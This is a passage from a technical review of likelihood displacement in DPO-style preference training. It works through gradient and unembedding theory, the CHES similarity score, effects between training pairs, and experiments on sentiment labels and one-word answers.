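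The zero effect before the difference also results from the simplification. In an appendix, Yuan and colleagues consider a model with a trainable final layer that all positions share, and a pair of responses that differ only in their last token. In this model, a long shared opening can make the probabilities of both responses fall or both rise. For example, if the dispreferred last token also appears several times in the shared opening, lowering its probability at the end tends to lower it in those earlier places too, which makes both responses less likely.

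When two long responses differ in only a few words, the positive inner products between identical tokens can easily outweigh the negative ones between competing tokens.

### One-token responses and the geometry of the vocabulary

Razin and colleagues start from the last step of the network's computation. The network turns the text so far into a vector $h$, called the hidden embedding. Each token $z$ in the vocabulary has a vector $W_z$, called the token unembedding, which is the same in every context. The token's score is the inner product $W_z\cdot h$. Their analysis treats $h$ and $W_z$ as trainable parameters and ignores the layers that compute $h$.

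Take a prompt whose preferred and dispreferred responses are single tokens with unembeddings $W_+$ and $W_-$ and probabilities $\pi_+$ and $\pi_-$. A DPO step moves $h$ in the direction $W_+ - W_-$, which raises the preferred token's score relative to the dispreferred one's. It also moves $W_+$ towards $h$ and $W_-$ away from it. Let $\bar W$ be the average of all the unembeddings, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. Regrouped, the formula in the paper is

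$$\Delta \log \pi(y^+\mid x) \approx C\Big[(W_+-\bar W)\cdot(W_+-W_-) + (1-\pi_+ +\pi_-)\lVert h\rVert^2\Big].$$

The part with $\lVert h\rVert^2$ comes from changing the unembeddings and is never negative. The other part comes from moving $h$ and can have either sign. Expanding it gives the term $-(1-\pi_+ +\pi_-)\,W_+\cdot W_-$, so with everything else fixed, a larger inner product between the two unembeddings lowers the preferred token's probability more. This is the simplest form of the similarity explanation. The expansion also contains $-\sum_z \pi_z\, W_z\cdot(W_+-W_-)$, summed over all the other tokens, which further lowers the preferred token's probability when the unembeddings of likely alternatives point in the direction of $W_+-W_-$.

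An invented example shows how the two terms combine. Suppose the vocabulary contains only "No", "Never" and "Yes", $h=(0,1)$, and we train the model to prefer "No" over "Never". The changes are in units of $C$.

| Token | Unembedding | Probability | Change in score | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | (1, 2) | 0.67 | +3 | −0.3 |
| Never (dispreferred) | (3, 0) | 0.09 | −7 | −10.3 |
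| Yes | (−3, 1) | 0.24 | +8 | +4.7 |

The score of "No" rises, but its probability falls, because a token's log-probability rises only if its score rises by more than the probability-weighted average increase, which is 3.3 here. We can think of the first coordinate as how strongly a word denies something. "Never" is a stronger denial than "No", so moving away from "Never" means moving towards "Yes".

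The preferred token's probability can fall only if some third token gains more score than it does. It therefore cannot fall in a two-token vocabulary, however similar the two tokens are. Similarity is not strictly required either, because the preferred token can fall even when $W_+\cdot W_-$ is zero, if likely alternatives align strongly enough with $W_+-W_-$. If the two unembeddings are identical, $h$ does not move and the preferred token rises.

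The same geometry may explain why probability can shift to words with the opposite meaning, as it often did when Razin and colleagues trained models to prefer "No" over "Never". The difference $W_+-W_-$ has a part along $W_+$ and a part at right angles to it. Moving $h$ along the perpendicular part leaves the preferred token's score unchanged but changes the scores of other tokens. Directions among unembeddings often correspond to meanings, so this movement can raise the scores of words unrelated or opposed in meaning to the preferred one.

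The perpendicular part was longer for all six combinations of model and token pair in the paper. The gap was widest for Gemma-2B with "No" and "Never" (3.14 against 0.16). For Llama-3-8B with "Sure" and "Yes", the lengths were nearly equal (0.71 and 0.67). Near-equality is weak evidence, because two unrelated vectors of the same length at right angles would also give equal parts. A long perpendicular part allows probability to move to other tokens, but it doesn't show that those tokens have the opposite meaning. Finding out which tokens gain probability requires computing $W_z\cdot(W_+-W_-)$ for each of them.

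### Why frozen hidden embeddings prevent the fall

Suppose training can change the unembeddings but not $h$. The part of the formula that comes from moving $h$ disappears, leaving

$$\Delta \log \pi(y^+\mid x) \approx C\,(1-\pi_+ +\pi_-)\lVert h\rVert^2 \ge 0 .$$

Razin and colleagues prove that in this setting, with one training pair and one-token responses, the preferred token never loses probability during training. Yuan and colleagues reach a compatible result for a model that initially gives $M$ tokens equal probability. The inner product of the two gradients is then $-\lVert h\rVert^2/M$, and each gradient's squared norm is $(M-1)\lVert h\rVert^2/M$, so the preferred token's probability rises and the dispreferred token's falls.

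With $h$ fixed, each token's score depends only on its own unembedding. Lowering the score of "Never" doesn't change the score of "No", and "Never" loses probability to the other tokens, including "No". Moving $h$ changes every score at once. In the example above, freezing $h$ would turn the fall of 0.3 for "No" into a rise of about 0.4.

A simplified model with frozen hidden embeddings therefore cannot reproduce displacement for a single pair of one-token answers, whatever the tokens are. It can for longer responses, because every position uses the same unembeddings and a change at one position affects the others, as with the repeated word in a shared opening.

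### Longer responses

For longer responses, write $h_k^+$ for the hidden embedding from which the model predicts the $k$-th preferred token, and $h_j^-$ for the one from which it predicts the $j$-th dispreferred token. If the responses differ from the first token on, the result is

$$\Delta \log \pi(y^+\mid x) \approx C\Big[m + S - \sum_{k,j}\alpha^-_{kj}\,h_k^+\cdot h_j^- + \sum_{k,j}\alpha^+_{kj}\,h_k^+\cdot h_j^+\Big].$$

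Here $m$ is never negative, and $S$ contains the unembedding terms from the one-token case, applied to the first token of each response. If the responses begin with the same tokens, $S$ uses the first tokens that differ instead. The formula holds for every loss that depends only on the margin, but the value of $C$ depends on the loss.

The first double sum compares every position in the preferred response with every position in the dispreferred one. The second compares the positions of the preferred response with one another, including each with itself. The coefficients are inner products of the residuals from the previous section:

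$$\alpha^-_{kj} = \big(e_{y_k^+}-\pi_k^+\big)\cdot\big(e_{y_j^-}-\pi_j^-\big),$$

and $\alpha^+_{kj}$ is the same with both positions taken from the preferred response. They lie between −2 and 2. In a vocabulary of two tokens, each with probability 0.5, the coefficient is 0.5 if the two positions contain the same token and −0.5 if they contain different ones. If the model is certain of the correct token at either position, the coefficient is zero, because there is nothing left to push.

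More closely aligned hidden embeddings push the probability of the preferred response down more strongly when $\alpha^-_{kj}$ is positive, and push it up when $\alpha^-_{kj}$ is negative.

These sums come from changes to the unembeddings. Training at one position shifts the unembeddings along that position's hidden embedding, which changes the scores at any other position in proportion to the inner product of the two hidden embeddings. This effect would occur even if the hidden embeddings were frozen. The fall of "No" in the one-token example required $h$ to change, so the two results describe different ways that training on one response affects another.

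The formula also helps fill the gap in the proof about shared endings. When two responses differ by one token, their hidden embeddings at matching positions after that token are usually close. If we treat these embeddings as equal to some $h$ but let the predictions differ slightly, the corresponding terms add up to $\lVert h\rVert^2$ times the change that Yuan and colleagues derived. The shared unembeddings connect the matching positions, which their free scores did not. They also connect positions that do not match, and the simpler theorem ignores those connections.

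### From the theorem to the CHES score

Computing all the coefficients requires the model's full predictions at every position. Razin and colleagues found that most of them were positive and replaced every one with 1. The double sums then collapse into products of two vectors. Let $s^+ = \sum_k h_k^+$ and $s^- = \sum_j h_j^-$ be the summed hidden embeddings of the two responses. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score, is

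$$\text{CHES}_x(y^+,y^-) = s^+\cdot s^- - \lVert s^+\rVert^2 .$$

Computing the score takes one forward pass of the model over the data and no gradients. The score depends on the model, so the same pair can score high for one model and low for another.

Suppose the preferred embeddings sum to $(2,1)$, so that $\lVert s^+\rVert^2 = 5$. If the dispreferred embeddings sum to $(3,1)$, the inner product is 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7 and the score is 7 − 5 = 2. If they sum to $(-1,2)$, the inner product is 0 and the score is 0 − 5 = −5. The theory predicts a larger fall, or a smaller rise, for the first pair.

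The score has the same form as the earlier condition for a fall, $g_w\cdot g_l - \lVert g_w\rVert^2 > 0$, but uses summed hidden embeddings instead of gradients. It leaves out $m$ and $S$, so zero is not the exact boundary between a rise and a fall. The score works better for ranking pairs than for predicting a rise or fall for a single pair.

The score does not measure similarity in the ordinary sense, although Razin and colleagues describe a higher score as meaning more similar responses. A response compared with itself scores zero, below the 2 in the example. Any pair of one-token responses also scores zero, because the model predicts both tokens from the same hidden embedding. "No" and "Never" therefore get the same score as "No" and "Yes", and only the unembedding terms can explain displacement in such cases.

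Near-duplicates such as the "Paris" and "Lyon" responses should have a CHES score near zero relative to $\lVert s^+\rVert^2$. They are equally long, and the model predicts most of their tokens from identical or similar text, so their summed embeddings should be almost the same. Yet by edit distance, the measure that Pal's group used, this pair is among the most similar possible. The theorem about shared endings can predict a fall in probability for this pair, because the residuals differ after "Paris" and "Lyon". CHES replaces the coefficients with 1, which discards those differences and the gain at the token where the responses diverge. A high CHES score and a long shared ending are therefore separate warning signs that have to be tested separately.

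### The assumptions behind the score

The derivation treats the hidden embedding of each text as a free parameter, so changing one embedding leaves the others unchanged. Real networks compute all hidden embeddings with the same layers, so a training step on one response usually also changes the embeddings of similar text in another. Once the two responses have diverged, the theorem includes only the spillover that passes through the unembeddings. The unembeddings are only one of the network's many matrices, and the rest of the network may account for more of the effect.

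Some training runs hardly change the unembeddings. In their summarisation experiments, where DPO lowered both log-probabilities, Yuan and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small add-on matrices and usually leaves the unembeddings as they were. If the unembeddings stayed fixed here, the double sums were zero in theory, and the fall came from changes to other weights. CHES could still be useful in such a run, because similar hidden embeddings may go along with strong spillover in the earlier layers, but the derivation does not establish this. Razin and colleagues defend the simplification on the grounds that it has been useful in other theoretical work and that the score performs well in their experiments.

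The analysis also uses gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small training steps, and gives the rate of change at one moment. A score computed before training is therefore only a prediction based on the initial model.

If a preferred response's probability falls early in training, it often seems to keep falling. Pipano and colleagues tracked individual preferred responses over four passes through the training data with DPO. Of those whose probability fell in the first pass, 99.63% kept falling in each of the next three. However, the first pass contains many steps, so this does not test whether the gradients at the very start predicted the fall. The persistence also depends on the loss. The same share was only 4.21% under SquaredPO, a modified loss that pulls the model harder towards the reference model when a preferred response loses probability.

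Setting the coefficients to 1 is the roughest step. Across three models and two preference datasets, Razin and colleagues found that on average just over 69% of the coefficients were positive, and they acknowledge that the number of negative ones is "not negligible". The coefficients also vary in size. Where the model assigns the correct token a probability near 1, the true coefficient is close to zero, but CHES gives that position the same weight as one where the model is unsure. Fluent text contains many predictable tokens, so the score may give much of its weight to positions that contribute little to the update.

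The theory is less informative about which responses gain probability. For any third response, the paper derives a similar formula based on how that response's hidden embeddings align with those of the preferred and dispreferred responses. But the signs of the coefficients are hard to predict for an arbitrary response, so Razin and colleagues draw no general conclusion about whether the displacement will be benign. All these formulas describe training on a single pair. A separate theorem covers several pairs with one-token responses.

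### The effect of response length

Hidden embeddings in current models tend to point in broadly similar directions. Razin and colleagues found that more than 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings of different responses were positive for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback. Each additional token in the dispreferred response therefore tends to add positive terms to $s^+\cdot s^-$ without changing $\lVert s^+\rVert^2$.

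To isolate the effect, suppose that every inner product between two hidden embeddings has the same positive value $a$. With $L_w$ preferred tokens and $L_l$ dispreferred ones, the score becomes

$$\text{CHES} = a\,L_w L_l - a\,L_w^2 = a\,L_w\,(L_l-L_w).$$

The score is $200a$ with 20 preferred tokens and 30 dispreferred ones, and $-300a$ with the lengths swapped. The content of the responses doesn't affect the score here, because all the embeddings are assumed to be equally similar. In real data, high-scoring pairs often have a longer dispreferred response, and low-scoring pairs often have a longer preferred one.

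It is partly justified for the CHES score to depend on length, because a longer dispreferred response can have a larger gradient and so make a fall in the preferred response's probability more likely. But length is different from similarity, so if pairs with high CHES scores show larger falls, the cause may be that their responses are similar, that the dispreferred one is longer, or both.

Selecting data by the raw score would also favour pairs with long preferred responses and short dispreferred ones, and could teach the model to write at greater length. To avoid this, Razin and colleagues define a length-normalized version that uses average hidden embeddings instead of sums:

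$$\overline{\text{CHES}}_x(y^+,y^-) = \frac{s^+\cdot s^-}{L_w L_l} - \frac{\lVert s^+\rVert^2}{L_w^2}.$$

If all inner products are equal, the normalized score is zero whatever the lengths of the two responses. Normalizing can also change the sign of a pair's score. The earlier sums $(2,1)$ and $(3,1)$ gave a raw score of 2, but if they come from two preferred tokens and four dispreferred ones, the normalized score is 7/8 − 5/4 = −0.375.

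The normalized score is a practical correction and does not follow from the theorem for DPO. It fits SimPO's length-normalized loss better. If we repeat the derivation with SimPO's weights and again set the coefficients to 1, the downward push on the preferred response equals $L_w$ times the normalized score. For DPO, the raw score is closer to the theory, and the length of the dispreferred response is part of what it measures.

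## Effects between different training pairs: theory and single-step measurements

Most preference datasets contain thousands of pairs with different prompts, and training on each pair updates the same parameters. A preferred response can therefore lose probability because of training on pairs with unrelated prompts.

The first-order formula for a single pair extends to this case. Number the pairs from 1 to $n$, write $g_i^+$ and $g_i^-$ for the gradients of pair $i$'s preferred and dispreferred log-probabilities, and let $C_j$ be the positive step factor for pair $j$. One DPO step on the whole dataset changes the preferred response of pair $i$ by

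$$\Delta \log \pi(y_i^+\mid x_i) \approx \frac{1}{n}\Big[C_i\big(\lVert g_i^+\rVert^2 - g_i^+\cdot g_i^-\big) + \sum_{j\neq i} C_j\big(g_i^+\cdot g_j^+ - g_i^+\cdot g_j^-\big)\Big].$$

The term before the sum is the effect of the response's own pair, and each term in the sum is the effect of another pair. Pair $j$ lowers the probability of $y_i^+$ when the gradient of $y_i^+$ has a larger inner product with the gradient of $y_j^-$ than with that of $y_j^+$. This may happen because $y_j^-$ resembles $y_i^+$ more closely than $y_j^+$ does, or just because $y_j^-$ has a longer gradient.

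Small effects from other pairs matter most when they tend to have the same sign. Suppose a batch has 64 pairs, a preferred response's own pair contributes +60, and each of the other 63 contributes −1. The total is −3, so the response loses probability. If the 63 small effects had random signs, they would typically add up to only about 8 in either direction, and the response would gain probability.

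### A theorem for one-token responses

Razin and colleagues derive the terms in the sum for datasets in which every response is a single token and no prompt appears twice. They use the same simplified model as before, in which the hidden embedding of each prompt is a separate trainable vector. Write $x$ for the prompt we are watching, with preferred token $y^+$, and $\tilde x$ for the prompt of another pair, which prefers $\tilde y^+$ to $\tilde y^-$. The other pair contributes

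$$\frac{\tilde C}{n}\;\alpha\;\, h_x\cdot h_{\tilde x}$$

to the change in $\log\pi(y^+\mid x)$. Here $\tilde C$ is the other pair's step factor, and the coefficient is

$$\alpha = \mathbb{1}[y^+=\tilde y^+] - \mathbb{1}[y^+=\tilde y^-] + \pi(\tilde y^-\mid x) - \pi(\tilde y^+\mid x),$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

The formula follows from the unembeddings, which both prompts share. A training step on $\tilde x$ cannot move $h_x$ in this model, but it moves the unembedding of $\tilde y^+$ towards $h_{\tilde x}$ and that of $\tilde y^-$ away from it. After prompt $x$, the score of $\tilde y^+$ therefore rises in proportion to $h_x\cdot h_{\tilde x}$, and the score of $\tilde y^-$ falls by the same amount. The first two terms of $\alpha$ are the change in the preferred token's own score, and the last two subtract the probability-weighted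 average score change.

Suppose the preferred response to a prompt is "No" and the dispreferred response is "Never". The model gives "No" a probability of 0.6, "Never" 0.2, "Yes" 0.1 and "Sure" 0.02, and the remaining 0.08 goes to other tokens. The table shows how training on each of three possible pairs with other prompts would change these four log-probabilities, in units of $\tilde C\,h_x\cdot h_{\tilde x}/n$. The "No" column is $\alpha$, and the other columns come from a companion theorem about where the probability goes.

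| Preference in the other pair | No | Never | Yes | Sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never over No | −0.60 | +1.40 | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| Yes over Sure | −0.08 | −0.08 | +0.92 | −1.08 |
| No over Yes | +0.50 | −0.50 | −1.50 | −0.50 |

Training on a pair with "Never" preferred to "No" lowers the probability of "No", as expected, because the pair contradicts the original preference, while training on a pair with "No" preferred to "Yes" supports that preference and raises the probability of "No".

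Training on the pair that prefers "Yes" to "Sure" lowers the probability of "No" and "Never", even though neither is in the pair. The update raises the score of "Yes" and lowers that of "Sure". Because "Yes" is more likely than "Sure" after this prompt, the probability-weighted average score goes up, and every token whose score stays the same loses a little probability. The reverse preference, "Sure" over "Yes", would raise "No" by 0.08.

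Pairs that do not contradict each other can therefore still lower the probability of each other's preferred responses. The log-probabilities of "No" and "Never" fall by the same amount, so the margin between them stays the same, and so does the DPO loss on that pair. Because the loss does not reflect the preferred response becoming less likely, the pair's own updates do not get stronger to counteract the drop.

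The sign of the effect does not depend on what the responses mean. Training on a pair with "Yes" preferred to "Never" would raise "No" by 0.1, even though "Yes" is the opposite of "No", because "Never" is more likely than "Yes" after this prompt.

A coefficient of −0.08 is small, but the effects of many such pairs can add up. Suppose training changes the unembeddings and leaves the hidden embeddings fixed. The pair's own contribution to "No" is then $0.6\lVert h_x\rVert^2$, in units of its step factor divided by $n$. Eight pairs that prefer "Yes" to "Sure" would contribute $-0.64\lVert h_x\rVert^2$ if their step factors were the same and their prompts had embeddings equal to $h_x$, so "No" would lose probability. Freezing the hidden embeddings is guaranteed to keep a preferred token from losing probability only when training on a single pair, and this can fail for a dataset.

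The magnitude of each coefficient is also at most $2(1-\pi(y^+\mid x))$. If earlier SFT had raised the probability of "No" to 0.99, every coefficient would lie between −0.02 and +0.02. Other pairs would have little effect at first and more as "No" lost probability. The pair's own effect through the unembeddings grows in the same way, so we cannot tell from this alone whether a fall in the probability of "No" would speed up.

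### When the other pairs push in the same direction

These signs hold if $h_x\cdot h_{\tilde x}$ is positive. Razin and colleagues report that it almost always is for prompts from the same dataset. In Persona, each prompt contains a statement and the model says whether it agrees. For the "ends justify means" part of that dataset, they found that every inner product between prompts was positive for OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B.

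These prompts share a topic and a format, so they are a favourable case. A coding question and a request for a poem might have a much smaller inner product, which would weaken the effect even if it stayed positive.

For pairs that do not contradict each other, a step on the other pair can raise or lower the probability of the preferred response to prompt $x$, depending on whether $\tilde y^+$ or $\tilde y^-$ is more likely after $x$. SFT on the preferred responses probably makes a fall more likely, because it trains the model to produce $\tilde y^+$ after $\tilde x$, which also makes $\tilde y^+$ more likely after $x$ if the two prompts have similar embeddings. Preference training then widens the gap between $\tilde y^+$ and $\tilde y^-$, because each step on the other pair raises $\tilde y^+$ and lowers $\tilde y^-$ after both prompts. The coefficient therefore becomes more negative, although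 the other pair's shrinking step factor works against this.

The similarity in this theorem is between prompts, and the theorem has no term for resemblance between different response tokens from different pairs. Under the theorem, a pair that disprefers "Nope" lowers the score of "Nope" and leaves the score of "No" unchanged. In a real network, the same layers compute all the hidden embeddings, so training against "Nope" could also lower "No". The theorem also attributes the whole effect between pairs to the unembeddings, so it predicts no effect when training leaves them unchanged, as LoRA usually does.

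### Dataset size

Razin and colleagues suggest that these results partly explain why displacement worsened as the number of training examples grew, an observation they credit to Tajwar and colleagues.

In one pass through $n$ pairs, a preferred response's own pair pushes its probability up once, and the other $n-1$ pairs also affect it. The other pairs therefore have more total influence in a larger dataset, but whether they raise or lower the probability depends on which preferences the dataset contains.

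If "No" were preferred to "Never" for every prompt in the example, each additional pair would have a coefficient of +0.6 and would make "No" more likely, so adding data would help keep the preferred response's probability from falling.

A dataset with two opposite labels behaves differently. The tweets used by Yuan and colleagues are close to this case if we treat each sentiment label as one token. Suppose the model gives the label "positive" a probability of 0.7 for a positive tweet and "negative" 0.3. Another positive tweet then contributes with a coefficient of +0.6, and a negative tweet with −0.6. With equal numbers of both and equal step factors, the effects cancel exactly if the embeddings are equally similar. The preferred label gains from the other pairs only if the tweet's embedding is closer to those of other positive tweets than to those of negative ones. Early in training, before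 the model separates the two groups well, the other pairs may barely raise the preferred label's probability, or may lower it.

In the two runs by Tajwar and colleagues described earlier, the preferred response gained probability on the dataset they describe as about ten times larger. This suggests that larger datasets don't simply cause more displacement, but the runs differed in too many other ways to isolate the effect of size. Razin and colleagues produced displacement in models of up to eight billion parameters by training on a single prompt, so a large dataset isn't necessary for it.

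### One step on a single pair and on a batch

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, looked for effects between pairs by taking one gradient step and measuring what changed. They used 64 prompts with four responses each. GPT-4o supplied a preferred response, a contrasting dispreferred one and a third that a person checked for differences in meaning and style from the other two. The researchers made the fourth by hand, editing the preferred response with synonyms, paraphrases or punctuation changes that kept its meaning.

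In one version of the experiment, the researchers took a gradient step on a single pair, recorded the changes for that prompt's four responses, and restored the original parameters before repeating this for the next pair. In the other version, they took one step on the whole batch and then measured the same responses. The appendix describing this experiment does not name the model, but the paper's other language model experiments used an eight-billion-parameter Llama model after SFT.

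| Response | After a step on its own pair | After a step on the whole batch |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Rose | Fell for many prompts |
| Dispreferred | Fell | Less clear effect than after the single-pair step |
| Reworded version of the preferred | Rose noticeably | Open to effects from all pairs |
| Unrelated | Almost no change | Open to effects from all pairs |

Kim and colleagues emphasise the batch result for preferred responses. They call the influence of one pair on related responses elsewhere "semantic spillover" and suggest that it may cause displacement.

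The paper's own theorem does not predict that preferred responses lose probability. The theorem compares the fraction of comparisons a response wins in the data with the fraction the current model implies. If the actual win rate is higher, a gradient step raises the response's probability. A preferred response that appears in only one pair has an actual win rate of 1, while its implied rate is 0.5 at the start of training and always below 1. The theorem therefore predicts that the response's probability rises at every step, and that the probability of any response outside the data does not change.

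The theorem reaches this result because it treats the probability of each response as changing independently of the others. In the formula at the start of this section, that means keeping $\lVert g_i^+\rVert^2$ and dropping every inner product between two different responses. The theorem therefore doesn't account for the observed rise of the reworded response or the observed fall of preferred responses in the batch.

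The single-pair steps are good evidence of causation because each measurement starts from the same parameters and involves one update, which must have produced the change. They show that changing the probability of one response moves that of a close variant in the same direction and hardly affects that of an unrelated response. They also show that the dispreferred response in a pair was usually not similar enough to the preferred one, or its gradient was not large enough, to lower the preferred one's probability. If spillover explains the batch result, most of it must have come from other pairs, so removing pairs whose two responses are similar would not necessarily prevent it.

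The batch step is harder to interpret. Kim and colleagues describe the update as averaging, but their formula sums the gradients of all the pairs without dividing by the number of pairs. If they ran the update as written, the step for a batch of 64 pairs could be up to 64 times as long as a typical single-pair step. Long steps tend to leave log-probabilities lower than the first-order formula predicts, so some of the fall could come from step length.

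The experiment also did not compare batches of similar pairs with batches of dissimilar pairs, so it shows that preferred responses can do worse in a batch than alone, but not that similarity between the pairs is the reason. A direct test would measure all 64 preferred responses after each of the 64 single-pair steps, giving 4,096 effects. If first-order spillover explains the batch result, the effects on each response should add up to its change in the batch, and the largest effects should come from the most similar pairs.

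The reworded variant resembles the preferred response, so its rise shows that an increase in one response's probability can spread to a similar response. The similarity explanation depends on decreases spreading in the same way. Measuring a reworded version of the dispreferred response would have tested for this.

### Rephrased and unrelated responses over a training run

Ren and Sutherland tracked groups of responses, including rephrased versions of the original responses, throughout SFT and DPO on preference data such as Anthropic-HH. One prompt asks how to cheat in poker, and the preferred response is "What do you mean by cheating?" They had a GPT model rephrase this response in two ways. One version kept the meaning ("Could you clarify what you mean by cheating?"), and the other kept the form but changed the meaning ("What do you mean by playing?"). They made the same two kinds of variant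 for the dispreferred response.

They also tracked the preferred answer to a different training prompt, an unrelated sentence written by a GPT model, and the words of the preferred response in random order. This range lets them compare similarity in meaning with similarity in wording, which a single measure such as edit distance would mix together.

During SFT, training on the preferred response made other responses to the same prompt more likely, but the scrambled sentences, which resemble it least, quickly lost probability. Preferred responses to other training prompts also kept becoming more likely as responses to this prompt, even though they did not answer its question. The direction of this effect matches Razin and colleagues' theorem, in which training on another pair moves probability towards that pair's preferred token. Ren and Sutherland suggest that the effect could also explain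 why a fine-tuned model sometimes answers one question with facts or phrases from the answer to another.

It also supports the earlier argument about SFT. If SFT makes other prompts' preferred answers more likely after a given prompt, it helps create the condition under which pairs that do not contradict each other lower the probability of that prompt's preferred response.

Human judgments of similarity did not reliably predict similarity in the model. Ren and Sutherland found that two texts written by the same language model could be very similar by the kernel measure even when their meanings were unrelated. An unrelated sentence from a GPT model is therefore an imperfect control for other GPT-written responses. This caused no obvious problem in Kim and colleagues' training steps on single pairs, where the probability of the unrelated GPT-4o response barely changed.

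Under DPO, all the tracked responses lost probability, as Ren also describes in his thesis. Unrelated responses lost probability much faster than they had during SFT, even with a smaller learning rate. Ren and Sutherland attribute this to the squeezing effect, in which lowering the probability of an unlikely response moves probability to whatever was already most likely.

*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) describes a similar experiment with computer code. The researchers sampled 500 training examples. For a task in which the preferred program is the correct one, they added programs similar to the preferred and dispreferred ones. DPO again made all the responses less likely, with the largest drops for the dispreferred programs and their variants.

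We would expect that ordering from spillover, because the variants were never in the training data and their probabilities can only have changed through updates on other responses. The fall shared by all responses is much weaker evidence, because a response can become less likely without resembling anything in the data. For example, "No" becomes less likely when the model learns to prefer "Yes" to "Sure". The total fall in the preferred response's probability includes both this shared fall and the effect of similarity. To measure the effect of similarity, we have to compare a response's fall with that of unrelated responses of similar length and starting probability.

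Unlike Kim and colleagues' single-step measurements, these curves cover long stretches of training, but each point combines the effects of many updates. Ren analyses what changes the probability of one preferred response over a pass through $N$ prompts. Training on the response's own pair raises its probability, gradients from the other prompts affect it in between, and the squeezing effect lowers it. The curves don't show how much each of these contributes.

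Researchers could partly separate the effect of a response's own pair from the effects of other pairs by recording the probability of each preferred response before and after every update. When a batch does not include the response's own pair, any change in its probability must come from other pairs or from optimizer momentum carried over from earlier steps. When the batch does include that pair, researchers would also need to repeat the update without it. Adding up single-step effects measured on the initial model would not be enough, because those effects change during training.

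## Experiments with purpose-built pairs

In ordinary preference data, pairs with similar responses also differ from other pairs in length, topic and quality. Researchers can partly separate these effects by writing the pairs themselves and choosing how much text the two responses share. They have done this with sentiment labels for tweets, one-word answers to yes-or-no questions, and worked solutions to mathematics problems.

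### Sentiment labels with shared text around them

Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 124 million parameters, to label tweets such as "1 week to my Birthday!" as positive or negative. The preferred response gave the correct label and the dispreferred response gave the opposite one. They wrote the responses in four formats and, after an SFT stage, trained the model with DPO on each.

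| Format | Response for a positive label | Shared words before the label | Shared words after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single token | Positive | 0 | 0 |
| Short ending | Positive sentiment | 0 | 1 |
| Long ending | Positive sentiment based on my judgement | 0 | 5 |
| Opening and ending | It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement | 3 | 5 |

The preferred response's log-probability rose only in the single-token format. It fell with the short ending and further with the long one, as the theorem about shared endings predicts.

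The gradients followed a similar order. In the single-token format, the cosine similarity between the two responses' gradients dropped quickly and then stayed negative. It was positive with the short ending and higher with the long one.

Yuan and colleagues also compared gradients token by token for one example in the fourth format. The gradients of "positive" and "negative" had a negative inner product. Where the two responses had the same word in the same place, the cosine was much higher, and for some words it was close to 1. The words "It has a" follow exactly the same text in both responses, so their gradients are identical and their cosine must be 1. Only the words after the label test whether the same word has similar gradients when the preceding text differs.

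A high cosine for whole responses can also be harmless. If the gradients of the two labels are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), their cosine is 0, and a DPO step raises the preferred log-probability by $C$, the positive step factor. Adding a shared opening that contributes (0, 0, 3) to both gradients raises the cosine to 0.9. But the squared norm is now 10 and the inner product 9, so their difference is still 1 and the preferred log-probability still rises by $C$. Shared endings have much the same effect when the model processes them almost identically after either label. The rise in cosine with longer endings therefore shows that the gradients overlap more, but not that the overlap caused the larger fall.

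The measured gradients satisfied the condition for a rise in both formats with an ending, so the experiment confirms the predicted order of the falls better than the predicted mechanism. The theorem also requires the ending to be more likely after the preferred label than after the dispreferred one. Each label is correct for some tweets, so SFT on the correct answers would teach the model to continue "Positive" and "Negative" with the same words. The ending should then be about equally likely after either label, and each shared word should lose very little probability.

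Length is another possible explanation. If the correct label's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9, its log-probability rises by 0.59, out of a maximum possible gain of 0.69. If the model starts out almost certain of the ending, the ending's probability can only fall. To cancel the label's gain, a one-word ending would have to fall to about 0.56, but each word of a five-word ending would only have to fall to 0.89. The same arithmetic applies to any extra words that become less likely during DPO, whether or not the two responses share them.

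A better control would give the two labels different endings of the same length, such as "Positive sentiment based on my judgement" and "Negative feeling according to this reader". If the probability of the preferred response fell just as far with these endings, shared wording would not be the cause of the drop.

### One prompt and one-word answers

Razin and colleagues used single-token responses with no surrounding text. They took 1,000 prompts from the Persona dataset, each asking "Is the following statement something you would say?" about a different statement. For SFT, they gave each statement expressing the view that ends justify means a random label from "No", "Never", "Maybe" and "Perhaps". The other statements got a random label from "Yes", "Yeah", "Sure", "Certainly" and "Absolutely". After one pass of SFT, they picked a single prompt, chose one preferred and one dispreferred token,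 and ran 100 steps of DPO on that pair alone.

They repeated this with ten different prompts for each combination of model and tokens. To rule out unstable training as a cause, they kept only the runs in which the loss fell at every step, which left five to ten runs per combination. The "largest fall" column comes from the paper's main table, and the next column comes from its appendix.

| Model | Preference | Largest fall in the preferred token's probability | Change from the start to step 100 | Gaining tokens with a different meaning |
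|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | +0.18 | None listed |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Leading gainer in only one of eight runs (+0.02) | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | +0.71 | None listed |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | +0.84 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Not a leading gainer | None listed |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | +0.86 | Maybe, No, Never |

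They also ran DPO without the SFT stage and replaced DPO with IPO. In every combination, the preferred token's probability again fell at some point.

| Model | Preference | Largest fall, DPO without SFT | Largest fall, IPO after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.89 to 0.74 | 0.89 to 0.74 |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.98 to 0.85 | 0.88 to 0.01 |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.86 to 0.28 | 0.07 to 0.06 |
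| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.46 to 0.36 | 0.62 to 0.59 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.94 to 0.10 | 0.99 to 0.95 |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.99 to 0.00 | 0.91 to 0.66 |

The two entries for OLMo-1B with "Yes" over "No" are identical, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. Most of the falls are smaller with IPO, but the loss itself may not be the reason, because Razin and colleagues used a learning rate ten times lower for IPO to keep training stable.

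### What the reported falls measure

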